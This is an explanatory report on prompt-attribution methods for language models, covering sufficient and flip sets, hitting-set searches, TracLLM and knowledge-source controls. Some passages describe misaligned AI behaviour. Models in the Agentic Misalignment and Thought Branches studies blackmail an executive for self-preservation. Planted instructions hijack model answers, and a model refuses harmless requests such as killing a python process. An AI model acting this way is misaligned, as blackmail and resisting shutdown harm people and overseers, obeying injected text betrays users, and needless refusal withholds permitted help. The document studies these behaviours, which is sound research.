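Jansma tested the method on a small language model that classifies sentiment. He added one or two words to 25 opening phrases, such as "this movie is", and measured the change in the model's positivity score. For "horribly bad", the main effect was redundant and strongly negative, since each word is negative alone. For "really bad", the negative effect was unique to "bad". "Not bad" had a strong positive synergistic effect because the two words together reverse the meaning. It also had a negative redundant effect because the model scored both "not" and "bad" as negative when they appeared alone. A single interaction score would have combined the synergistic and redundant effects.

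The definition of redundancy is open to objection because it counts independent effects as partly redundant. If two units each add 1/2 independently, then e₁ = e₂ = 1/2 and e₁₂ = 1, so the method gives a redundant part of 1/2 and a synergistic part of 1/2. Most people would say that such units are neither redundant nor needed together. The redundant effect of "horribly bad" is weak evidence that one word makes the other superfluous, because two negative words whose effects just added together would also have a redundant effect. Jansma notes that critics have found this type of measure too simple and that other definitions would fit the same framework.

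With more units, the method also covers redundancy between groups. Jansma shows how to apply it to a single outcome instead of an average effect. For the refund, that version assigns the whole effect to one term, the redundancy between the pairs {A, C} and {B, C}, which describes the example exactly. But the number of terms rises from 4 for two units to 18 for three and 166 for four, and Jansma puts the practical limit at about five units.

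### An experiment with all 32 combinations

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five components that developers commonly add to a language model's instructions when they build an agent, a system that works through a task in several steps. The components were Planning, Tool Use, Memory, Structured Reasoning and Reflection. Each was a short block of text in the prompt, so each counts as an input unit here. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 HotpotQA questions under each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Liu scored the answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct ones.

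Because the paper lists all 32 scores, readers can run the four-condition test on any pair of components. With only Tool Use in the prompt, the score was 0.284. Adding Structured Reasoning alone lowered it to 0.217 and adding Reflection alone lowered it to 0.212, but adding both gave 0.271. The interaction is 0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = +0.126. The following table gives this interaction for all eight combinations of the other three components.

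| Other components present | With Tool Use | Without Tool Use |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.126 | −0.048 |
| Planning | +0.151 | −0.012 |
| Memory | +0.006 | +0.009 |
| Planning and Memory | +0.036 | −0.021 |

The average is +0.031, the same as the figure Liu reports for this pair from a regression with pairwise terms, but the individual values range from −0.048 to +0.151. Tool Use scored higher without either component, so the positive average doesn't mean that the two are needed together for a good score. Each component seems to offset harm done by the other.

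These differences may be largely noise. Liu repeated some of the combinations with ten random seeds, and Tool Use averaged 0.233 alone, 0.215 with Structured Reasoning, 0.193 with Reflection and 0.220 with both. These averages give an interaction of only +0.045, about a third of the original figure, with a standard error of about 0.02 if the four averages are treated as independent. The three-way interaction with Tool Use was +0.175 in the original run, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu describes it as exploratory.

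A model that gives each component a constant effect, with no interactions, explained 92 per cent of the variation among the 32 scores. Adding all the pairwise terms worsened predictions for combinations left out of the fit. Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently. But much of that 92 per cent comes from Tool Use, whose text includes the command for submitting an answer. Every combination with Tool Use scored at least 0.142, while the rest scored below 0.1. A model can predict this large difference well and still be wrong about whether Reflection helps a particular agent.

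Memory and Reflection were closer to redundant in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Adding Memory to Tool Use raised the model's score from 0.369 to 0.412, and adding Reflection instead raised it to 0.441. With both, the model scored 0.431, no better than with Reflection alone, so the interaction was −0.053. This result comes from one run on 100 questions, and both Llama models are well behind current ones.

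Liu also warns that adding components one at a time can miss the best combination. The warning holds in the refund example, where a search that starts from the background and adds one unit at a time finds no improvement at the first step, because no unit produces a refusal alone. Liu's own example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Liu claims that every single addition to Tool Use lowered accuracy on GSM8K, so the search would stop at 0.22. But in the paper's own results, Tool Use with Reflection reached 0.33, and adding Structured Reasoning then gave the best score of 0.43.

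### Separating two possible motives

The same design can help explain harmful behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments placed models, since superseded, in fictional companies where they could act against their employer. The experiments separately varied two possible motives: a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, and a threat to replace the model. If a model behaves harmfully when both are present, removing only the threat is a poor test of whether the threat matters, because the goal conflict may be enough on its own.

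High rates of harmful behaviour need careful interpretation. Suppose a model never misbehaves when neither of two motives is present, but does so in more than half of runs with either one alone. Those two rates add up to more than 100 per cent, which the rate with both motives cannot exceed, so the interaction in probability must be negative. This would show that the motives overlap in their effect on how often the model misbehaves, but not that the model treats them as the same reason, since two independent pressures could produce the same rates.

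## How can every sufficient set of inputs be found?

The four-condition test requires a pair of units. An analyst who has no pair in mind can instead search the whole prompt for sets of units that are enough for the decision. One such set is easy to find, but it can give a misleading account of the refund refusal. Only the full list, {A, C} and {B, C}, shows that either statement of the 30-day rule would have been enough together with C.

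### Backward deletion

The simplest search starts with the full prompt and deletes units one at a time, in some order, running the model after each deletion. If the decision changes, the experimenter puts the unit back before testing the next one. One pass takes one run per unit. If adding text to a prompt that produces the decision never changes that decision, the units left at the end form a minimal sufficient set, because a unit needed for the decision in a larger prompt is still needed after other units are deleted.

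In the refund example, suppose the experimenter tries deleting A first. The assistant still refuses with {B, C}, so A stays out. Deleting B or C next would turn the refusal into a refund, so both remain, and the search returns {B, C}. If the experimenter tries deleting B first, the search returns {A, C}. Three of the six possible orders lead to each result. Both results are correct, but someone who saw only {B, C} might conclude that the system instruction did not contribute to the refusal.

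*Delta debugging*, which software engineers use to shrink an input that crashes a program, speeds up the search by deleting whole blocks, then moving to smaller blocks when no large block can be removed. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to harmless requests that language models refuse. For "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", the search reduced the prompt to the word "kill", which was enough by itself to cause a refusal. *SkillReducer* (2026) uses the same method to shorten the descriptions that direct requests to an agent's skills.

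In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened a 1,749-character worked example that showed models how to turn programming requests into logical statements. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, their search removed an average of 65 per cent of the characters without changing the statements the models produced for two test inputs. The share removed ranged from 38 to 87 per cent, so some text could be removed for one model but not for another.

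Searches of this kind return one set, and their design can determine which one. Zhou and colleagues' version deletes blocks from the front of the prompt first. With the units in the order A, B, C, it would drop A and return {B, C}, but if the policy page came before the system instruction, it would return {A, C}. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) looks for the shortest stretch of recent text that lets a model predict the next token correctly and confidently. On the refund example, such a search would find {B, C} but could never find {A, C}, because B lies between A and C.

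Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt may contain several minimal triggers, but they return only one because listing them all would take too many queries. Their repair experiment gives some indirect evidence about the others. They had a model rewrite only the trigger, for example replacing "kill" with "terminate", which reduced unwarranted refusals by 69 per cent on average across two benchmarks. A separate second trigger would usually have kept the refusal in place, so most of the repaired prompts probably had none. The remaining refusals could be due to second triggers or to rewrites that still looked harmful.

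### Setting aside the set already found

Carter and colleagues developed a method called *sufficient input subsets* that continues after the first result:

1. Mask the features one at a time until none are left, each time choosing the one whose loss lowers the output least.
2. Put them back in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. The restored features are a sufficient set.
3. Set these features aside and repeat the search on the rest. Stop when the remaining features together no longer produce the decision.

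The masking continues until no features remain, because the output can fall below the threshold and later rise above it again, so stopping at the first drop could miss a smaller sufficient set. For 100 features, finding the first set takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 evaluations, although a computer can run many of them in parallel. In one beer review, the method found three separate groups of words that were each enough for a positive prediction about the beer's aroma.

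In the refund example, the method first masks A or B, since masking either one leaves the probability of refusal at 1. Suppose it masks B. It then finds {A, C} and sets both units aside, which leaves only B. The assistant grants the refund when it has only B, so the search stops. It misses {B, C} because C has already been set aside.

The method would find both {A} and {B} if C were in the background. But it cannot return two sufficient sets that overlap, because Carter and colleagues require the sets to be disjoint to keep the search feasible and the list short. If the prompt stated the rule five times, there would be five minimal sufficient sets, all containing C, and the method would return one. If any two of three warning signs were enough to block a message, it would return one of the three pairs. Carter and colleagues guarantee that the collection is complete only in the sense that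 masking every feature in it changes the decision, so it may still omit some sufficient sets.

### How sufficient sets and flip sets determine each other

Removing only A, instead of both A and C, would have left {B, C} intact. To find overlapping sets, a search has to break each known set by removing some of its members and keeping the others. Minimal flip sets make this systematic, because every sufficient set shares at least one member with every flip set, as long as adding text never undoes the decision.

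Every sufficient set shares at least one member with every flip set. Otherwise, removing the flip set would leave the sufficient set intact, and the decision would stay the same. But removing a flip set changes the decision by definition.

Conversely, any set S that shares a member with every minimal flip set is sufficient. If it were not, keeping only S would change the decision, so the units outside S would include a minimal flip set. That flip set would have no member in S, which contradicts the assumption.

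A *hitting set* of a list of sets shares at least one member with every set in the list. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flip sets, and vice versa. In the refund example, the minimal flip sets are {C} and {A, B}. A minimal hitting set contains C and either A or B, so the minimal sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}.

Raymond Reiter proved a result of this form in 1987, in a theory of how to diagnose faulty devices. He defined a conflict as a set of components that cannot all be working, given how the device behaved. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would account for every conflict, so it includes at least one component from each. In 2020, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues extended the result to machine-learning models in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. They call a minimal sufficient set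 an *abductive explanation*, which explains why the model made a prediction. A *contrastive explanation* corresponds to a minimal flip set and explains why the model did not predict something else.

### An alternating search

The relationship between sufficient sets and flip sets allows one search to find both. The experimenter keeps a list of each kind and, in every round, proposes a smallest set that includes at least one input from every known flip set and does not contain any known sufficient set.

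If the model makes the original decision with the proposed set, that set is a new minimal sufficient set. If it doesn't, the experimenter adds the other units one at a time and leaves out any that would restore the original decision. The units left out at the end form a new minimal flip set. The search on the refund example starts with empty lists and goes as follows.

| Round | Proposed set | Decision | Adding units | Set found |
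|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | grant | A and B can go in, C brings back the refusal | flip set {C} |
| 2 | {C} | grant | A and B each bring back the refusal | flip set {A, B} |
| 3 | {A, C} | refuse | – | sufficient set {A, C} |
| 4 | {B, C} | refuse | – | sufficient set {B, C} |
| 5 | no candidate left | – | – | search complete |

The search can stop in round 5 because the four sets determine the model's decision in all eight rows of the refund table. Every prompt either contains a sufficient set or lacks every member of a flip set.

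With three units, the search skips just one run, the one with B alone, but it skips more as the prompt gets longer. If the refund prompt contained 17 more sentences with no effect, the search would take at most 43 runs (21 in the first round, 20 in the second, and one in each of the next two), while testing every combination would take more than a million.

Ignatiev and colleagues used this kind of search to find every explanation for each example in six datasets. The models were collections of small decision trees. The average number of minimal sufficient sets per example ranged from 1.8 for Lending, a dataset about loans, to 59.2 for German, a dataset about credit applicants. The average number of queries per example ranged from about 16 to 748 across the datasets, and the maximum for a single example was 7,829.

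Those query counts don't transfer directly to language models. For each query, a logic solver had to prove something about all inputs that share certain feature values. This is possible for small trees but not for a large language model, which an experimenter can only run on particular prompts. Choosing which set to propose next also takes work. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but that current solvers can do it in practice.

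Some searches use hitting sets only to find one smallest sufficient set. The algorithm in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) stops as soon as a proposed set is sufficient. In the refund example, it would stop after round 3. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) proves that finding even one smallest sufficient set for a neural network is intractable in general, as is approximating its size. The paper's method instead trains networks to give a short sufficient set along with each prediction.

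### When there are too many sets to list

Suppose a decision requires ten facts and the prompt states each one twice. A minimal sufficient set contains one statement of each fact, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. But there are only ten minimal flip sets, each consisting of the two statements of one fact. These ten sets give the same information as the 1,024 and are few enough for a person to read.

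In other cases, there are fewer minimal sufficient sets than minimal flip sets. If a decision has ten separate reasons, each made up of two sentences that are needed together, there are ten minimal sufficient sets. Reversing the decision means breaking every reason, which takes either one of its two sentences, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 minimal flip sets.

Threshold rules can make both lists long. If a decision requires at least 10 of 20 warning signs, it has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets and 167,960 minimal flip sets. The rule "any 10 of these 20" explains the decision better than either list, but a search that outputs sets one at a time would not produce it.

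### TracLLM

An alternating search is easier with fewer units, so an experimenter with a long prompt may want to find the influential passages first. To find the K most influential passages, *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) divides the prompt into at most 2K groups and scores each group as a single unit. It keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats until each group contains one passage.

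TracLLM scores each group using the removal test, the keep-only test and Shapley values, and takes the highest of the three scores. For the Shapley values, it uses only the largest 20 per cent of a group's measured contributions. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the smaller contributions are uninformative, since a fact that needs a partner contributes almost nothing when it is added before its partner.

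TracLLM's theoretical guarantee covers two idealised patterns. In a *unanimity game*, the model gives the output exactly when every passage in a certain set is present. In an *existence game*, it gives the output exactly when at least one passage in the set is present. In both cases, TracLLM with Shapley values finds every passage in the set if K is at least the size of the set.

The refund refusal fits neither pattern, because it needs C together with either A or B, and the group search can fail on it. Suppose B and C fall into one group and A falls into another with some irrelevant text. The group with B and C produces a refusal by itself, and A's group never changes the outcome. A's group therefore scores 0, as a group of irrelevant text would, and the search can discard it. An exact Shapley calculation on the separate units would give A a score of 1/6.

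Wang and colleagues tested the method on attacks in which someone plants text to make a model give a wrong answer. In one experiment, they inserted an instruction at five random places in documents that were made up of MuSiQue passages and averaged about 11,000 words. In another, they planted five false texts for each question in a set from Natural Questions. The table compares how well different methods found the planted passages with Llama-3.1-8B when each method returned five passages. Precision is the share of returned passages that were planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method returned.

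| Method | Instructions: precision | Instructions: recall | Seconds | False texts: precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Keep-only test | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Shapley, few orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Each planted text can usually produce the wrong answer alone, so the removal test does badly, while the keep-only test does almost as well as TracLLM with much less compute. Recall for the instructions could not reach 1 because some instructions spanned two passages, so there were more than five passages to find.

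TracLLM's advantage is clearer when passages affect the output only in combination. Wang and colleagues planted two texts, one giving Bob's favourite phrase and the other telling the model to output that phrase. With GPT-4o mini, TracLLM's recall was 0.95, compared with 0.14 for the keep-only test. Shapley values based on 20 orders matched TracLLM in the five-instruction experiment, but took 1,876 seconds to compute, compared with 404 for TracLLM.

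If the model gives the same answer without the top K passages, TracLLM can run again on the rest. With ten planted instructions and K = 5, it needed 2.11 runs on average, and removing the passages it found lowered the attack's success rate from 79 to 1 per cent. Like Carter and colleagues' repeated search, this procedure can miss overlapping sets. In the refund example with K = 1, C has the highest score. Removing it ends the refusal, so the procedure would stop without finding either statement of the rule.

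### When added text undoes a decision

The guarantees for one-pass deletion and the alternating search assume that adding text never reverses a decision, a property called *monotonicity*. Language models often violate it. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that adding retrieved documents overturned 42 to 64 per cent of previously correct answers from models with up to 7 billion parameters. The paper attributes this more to the presence of extra text than to its quality. Larger models may be less easily distracted, but any model that follows instructions should change its decision when new text contains a valid exception.

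Suppose the refund prompt contains A and C, but not B. It also contains a manager's note, M, exempting the customer from the 30-day rule, and a later note, W, withdrawing the exemption. The assistant refuses the refund if the prompt contains A and C, unless it also contains M without W.

| Units kept | Decision |
|---|---|
| {A, C, M, W} | refuse |
| {A, C, M} | grant |
| {A, C, W} | refuse |
| {A, C} | refuse |

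If an experimenter tries deleting W first, the assistant grants the refund because the exemption applies again, so the experimenter restores W. The experimenter can then delete M, and the pass ends with {A, C, W}. This set is not minimal, because the assistant also refuses with only {A, C}. W was necessary only while M was present. A second pass would remove W, but in other cases even repeated passes can stop at a set from which no single input can be removed, although two could be removed together.

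Sufficient sets and flip sets also no longer have to share a member. For example, {A, C} passes the keep-only test and {W} is a flip set. An alternating search that had already found {W} would propose only sets containing W, so it could never find {A, C}.

The stricter retention rules of Rorseth and colleagues solve this problem by requiring the outcome to also hold for every larger set. {A, C} fails because adding M turns the refusal into a refund, while {A, C, W} passes. The minimal flip sets are {A}, {C} and {W}, and their only minimal hitting set is {A, C, W}. When retention rules replace the keep-only test, the relationship holds for any model whose output is a fixed function of the prompt. Ignatiev and colleagues get the same benefit by requiring the prediction to hold for all possible values of the other features, and *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) also defines sufficiency this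 way.

The stricter definition takes more runs to verify. If a prompt has 20 units and the proposed set has two, the other 18 can be added back in 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways. Rorseth and colleagues prune the search by skipping all subsets of any set that fails, since those subsets must fail too. In the original refund example, the failure of {A, B} rules out {A}, {B} and the empty set, which leaves five prompts to run instead of eight.

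When a full check is impractical, an experimenter can test the proposed set with random selections of the other units. If 5 per cent of all selections would change the decision, the chance that 60 random ones would all leave it unchanged is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. Sixty successes are good evidence that exceptions are uncommon, but the test could still miss a specific one, such as a single old note.

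### Random outputs and broken sentences

Errors accumulate in a deletion search because each step depends on the previous ones. Suppose a prompt has 20 units, of which two are necessary and 18 are irrelevant, and each run has a 10 per cent chance of giving the opposite of the model's usual decision. A search with one run per deletion gets all 20 steps right with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12 per cent. Taking the majority of five runs at each step raises this to 84 per cent but takes 100 runs instead of 20.

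Alfageeh and colleagues accept a deletion only if the output matches on both a first and a second run. With the same 10 per cent error rate, this would reduce the chance of accepting a harmful deletion to 1 per cent, but raise the chance of rejecting a harmless one to 19 per cent. The final prompt would probably work but might contain text the model doesn't need. In their experiment, Gemma-2-9B didn't need 63.5 per cent of the example when it always chose the most probable word, and 72.8 per cent when it chose words with some randomness. The length of a "minimal" prompt therefore depends on the model's settings as well as the text.

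Deletion can also leave text that no user would write. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by deleting whole sentences before they delete words. Even so, in one case they shorten "How can I create a misleading email for a security awareness training exercise?" to "create misleading". The model refuses both, but it may refuse the short version for a different reason, because that version lacks the harmless purpose and is barely a request. They recognise this possibility and describe the fragment as a minimal sufficient trigger rather than the unique root cause. Their repair experiment is better evidence about the original refusal because it changes the fragment inside a complete sentence.

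### What an unfinished search can establish

Most searches of long prompts will end before finding every set. If the model's output is stable and adding text doesn't undo the decision, the partial results can still support firm conclusions.

A single sufficient set shows that no unit outside it is necessary. To check whether it is the only minimal one, the experimenter deletes each member separately from the full prompt, which takes only one run per member (two for {A, C}). If every deletion changes the decision, every sufficient set must contain all of these members, so there is no other minimal set. If the decision stays the same after one of the deletions, the remaining prompt must contain a different minimal sufficient set. In the {A, C} example, the assistant still refuses without A, so a second set exists, and backward deletion from that prompt finds {B, C}.

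Finding one flip set shows that every sufficient set contains at least one member of that flip set. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that a feature appears in every explanation exactly when it forms a flip set by itself. Finding the flip set {C} therefore shows that the order record belongs to every sufficient set, even if the search never finds the rule.

A decision can change only if at least one unit is removed from each of its disjoint sufficient sets. The three groups of words in Carter and colleagues' beer review have no word in common, so reversing the prediction would require masking at least three words, one from each group. In the refund example, any two sufficient sets overlap, and deleting C alone reverses the decision.

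*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal flip set. A complete list of either kind therefore includes every unit that could have contributed to the decision, and any unit missing from it is irrelevant. An experimenter who has found all the minimal flip sets can identify the relevant units even if there are far too many sufficient sets to list. An incomplete list cannot show that a unit is irrelevant, because the unit may belong to a set that the search has not found.

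## What if a second source lies outside the text that is removed?

A search over A, B and C can find every set of inputs that is enough for the refusal, but only among inputs the experimenter can delete. Suppose the shop is so famous that the model learned its 30-day rule in training. The model then still refuses when both A and B are deleted, because the order record (C) and the remembered rule are enough. The only minimal sufficient set is {C}, so both written statements of the rule look irrelevant.

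Even after an experimenter deletes every visible copy of a piece of information, a model may recover it in two other ways. It may work the information out from details that remain. For example, if the experimenter deletes C but the customer writes on 15 February about something bought on New Year's Day, the assistant can calculate that the order is 45 days old. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may also write a deleted step again.

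### Knowledge from training

The simplest control is a closed-book test, in which the model answers the question without any documents. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) used one in a study of how a small model treats documents that support different answers. Without the documents, the model gave neither candidate answer on 1,131 of 1,386 questions (82 per cent). It gave the correct answer on 175, the misleading answer on 34, and an ambiguous reply on 46.

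Memory is an unlikely second source for those 1,131 questions, but the paper calls the test "a recall proxy, not proof of absent knowledge". A model may fail to recall a fact under one wording but recall it under another, and the rest of a document may prompt recall even after the fact is removed.

A correct closed-book answer shows that memory is enough when the prompt contains only the question, but it may not be enough when the prompt contains other text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that models ignored what they had learned in over 60 per cent of cases when a passage came before the question, even if the passage was irrelevant. Removing all the documents therefore removes the surrounding text as well as the fact. A closer comparison keeps the documents and deletes only the fact, or replaces the documents with irrelevant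 ones of similar length. Neither version shows which source the model used when it had both.

Another control changes the fact instead of deleting it. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses this control to test a method that stores passages in a model's weights, but it also works for prompts. The model is asked the same question about two copies of a passage, which differ only in the invented value they give for one fact. If the answers follow the invented values, the passage must have determined them, because the model's memory is the same both times.

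In the refund example, the experimenter would change 30 days to 60 in both A and B. An assistant that follows the text would then grant the refund, while one that relies on its memory would still refuse. Changing only A would make the two statements conflict, so the experimenter also needs a list of the copies for this control.

Changing a fact in the prompt shows whether a model follows the text or its memory when the two disagree, but in the original prompt they agreed. The model might rely on memory when the text confirms it and use the text only when they differ. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses such conflicts to identify the source of an answer. If the prompt states that Paris is the capital of Italy, the answer "Italy" is attributed to the text and "France" to memory, while the source of any other answer is left undefined. The result can also depend on how convincing the changed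 text is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites evidence that incoherent substitutions look implausible to models, whereas models followed fluent false passages 96 per cent of the time.

If the facts are fictional, the model can't answer from memory, so the removal and keep-only tests can work as they do in the refund table. The invented events in Ross and colleagues' experiments served this purpose. *Encode Once, Answer Many* also checks that, without the passage, the model answers questions about the fictional people and places only at chance level.

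However, fictional text can be harder to reason about. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing names, dates and numbers while keeping totals and the order of events consistent. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, all nine models did worse with the fictitious versions, by as much as 15.7 percentage points for one type of question. Yet when models answered incorrectly about a fictitious version, they rarely gave the answer from the real article. Familiarity seems to help in some way other than supplying the answer, so the gap in accuracy between real and fictional documents does not measure only how often a model recalls an answer instead of reading it.

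Researchers can also remove the knowledge from the model. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on anonymised text, which reduced the closed-book accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on SQuAD from 33.4 to 1.8 per cent. Testing such a model can show whether a document is enough to produce an answer when the model has almost no factual memory. But the retrained model is a different model, so the result can't show which source the original used.

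### A probe for the source of an answer

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to identify the source without creating a conflict. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish recalling a name from reading it. The training examples needed reliable labels, which they produced in four steps:

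1. GPT-4o mini picked up to three names of people, places or other entities from a Wikipedia passage.
2. The model under study tried to supply each name without the passage, in response to three different prompts. If any attempt succeeded, the name counted as known.
3. For a known name, GPT-4o mini deleted every mention from the passage, so the model had to recall it. It left an unknown name visible and deleted a different one, so the model had to read the name from the passage.
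4. The model completed a sentence that called for the name, and the researchers recorded its activations.

This gave about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main probe was linear, and it was scored by macro-F1, which weights both classes equally and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.91 to 0.92 on activations at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 on those at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording alone was enough to identify some of the labels but not most of them. The probe was also at least 92 per cent accurate on two other sets of questions, one that required reading and one that required recall.

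The researchers then applied the probe to questions that a model could answer either from memory or from the passage. The probe classified 87.1 per cent of these answers as coming from the passage, and Brink and colleagues conclude that models default to the text when either source is enough on its own. By design, the model also answered these questions correctly without the passage, so the removal test would find the passage unnecessary even where the probe indicates that the model used it. Both findings can be correct, because a model can use a source it does not need.

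The evidence for 87.1 per cent is weaker than for the other scores, because these answers have no independent label. The probe has to choose one source, although "both" might be the right description. It could also have learned only to detect whether the answer was in the prompt. In the training examples, the name was in the passage whenever the label was "reading" and absent whenever it was "recall", so such a probe would have done well. It would also have classified most answers with two sources as reading.

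Brink and colleagues tested for this shortcut with passages that contained the right answer in an unrelated context. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, which suggests that the probe relies partly on the answer's presence. They did not check that every passage was unrelated, so some of the apparent errors may have been correct.

### Attributes that other details reveal

Employers sometimes remove names from job applications so that a candidate's race or gender cannot affect the decision. But the rest of the résumé may contain other signs of these attributes.

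Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested names and colleges separately, using real résumés from information technology workers. In one experiment, they gave the same résumé a name associated with either Black or White candidates. In another, they anonymised the résumés and added a line about belonging to the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar academic standing in the same two regions. The prompt included a description of Meta's culture, an instruction not to discriminate, and a question about whether to interview the candidate.

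The table shows the gap in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate. A positive number means that candidates with the Black-associated name or college had a higher rate.

| Model | Names | Colleges, no names | Colleges, after internal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
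| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

After names were removed, colleges alone produced a gap at least about two thirds as large as the one names had produced. The comparison is rough because the two experiments also differed in other ways. For instance, Mistral recommended interviews for about 40 per cent of candidates in the first experiment and 58 per cent in the second. The experiments show that either cue can create a gap, but not whether a second cue adds anything when a résumé contains both. A four-condition test that crosses names with colleges would measure this.

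Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also indicate prestige, region or academic focus. They control for this with the internal intervention in the last column. They used a separate set of artificial scenarios to find the directions in which a model's activations differ between races and between genders, then held the activations at the midpoint along those directions while the model read the résumés. The gap shrank to about 2 points or less, as would be expected if the models had inferred race from the colleges. But the intervention also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate from 54 to 69 per cent, so it changed more than the influence of race.

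Reading the models' explanations could not replace this control. In the experiments with names, Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the explanations mentioned either attribute.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a study set in Singapore, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of cues. They wrote 100 résumés without demographic details and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. None of the résumés had names. The 18 models tended to favour cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, whereas Karvonen and Marks found gaps in favour of Black and female candidates. The direction of a bias in one setting therefore does not reliably predict its direction in another.

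As a more general control, Tan and colleagues also asked models to guess the deleted attribute from the remaining text. The models' macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. High scores mean that the attribute can still be inferred, but not that it affects the decision. Low scores are more reassuring, provided that the model guessing the attribute is at least as capable as the one making the decision.

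To find out which cues mattered, the researchers removed one category after another. Gemini 3 Flash's score for ethnicity stayed close to its initial 0.972 until they removed languages, when it fell to 0.130. This shows that languages are sufficient to reveal ethnicity. Other cues in the résumés, such as volunteering at a mosque or Bharatanatyam, an Indian classical dance, might well be sufficient too, but the researchers never tested them without languages, which they always removed last. Testing each category alone would settle this.

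Some cues are in the wording itself, so deleting a section can't remove them. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found gender-associated language in German résumés written by every model family it examined. Removing such cues means rewriting the text, which can change other things that affect the decision.

### Reasoning steps that come back

Suppose the shop's assistant writes "The refund window is 30 days" before refusing a refund. An experimenter deletes that sentence and lets the assistant continue from the same point. In 90 per cent of runs, the assistant restates the rule a few sentences later and refuses. In the other 10 per cent, it never restates the rule and grants the refund. The deletion seems to lower the refusal rate by only 10 points, but among runs in which the assistant doesn't restate the rule, the rate falls from 100 per cent to 0.

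In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues developed a way to measure this. They used a blackmail scenario adapted from the *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, in which a model reads emails showing that the company is about to wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail and generated 100 new continuations from each sentence.

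Their basic measure of a sentence's importance cuts the chain just before the sentence and keeps the continuations that begin with something different in meaning. It then compares the outcomes with those that follow the original sentence, using the formula

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(outcome | Sᵢ replaced) ‖ p(outcome | Sᵢ kept) ].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. Generating the replacement with the same model has an advantage over writing one by hand. In separate tests, handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect, while similar sentences the model had generated in that context could eliminate blackmail.

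The basic measure counts a continuation even if the deleted idea returns later. To see how persistently an idea returns, Macar and colleagues compute a *resilience* score:

1. Cut the chain before the target sentence and generate a new continuation.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the two are similar enough, cut the chain before the new sentence and repeat. Otherwise stop.

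The score is the number of times the idea reappears after being cut. In the refund example, if the rule has a 90 per cent chance of reappearing after each cut, it reappears nine times on average before it stops.

A stricter measure, *counterfactual++ importance*, uses the same formula but keeps only continuations in which the idea never reappears. On the basic measure, all types of sentence had roughly similar importance, from summaries of the situation to statements about survival. On the stricter one, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50 per cent, that corresponds to a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points. These statements were also the easiest to remove, with resilience scores of about 1 to 4. Macar and colleagues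 suggest that they are rationalisations more than causes of the blackmail.

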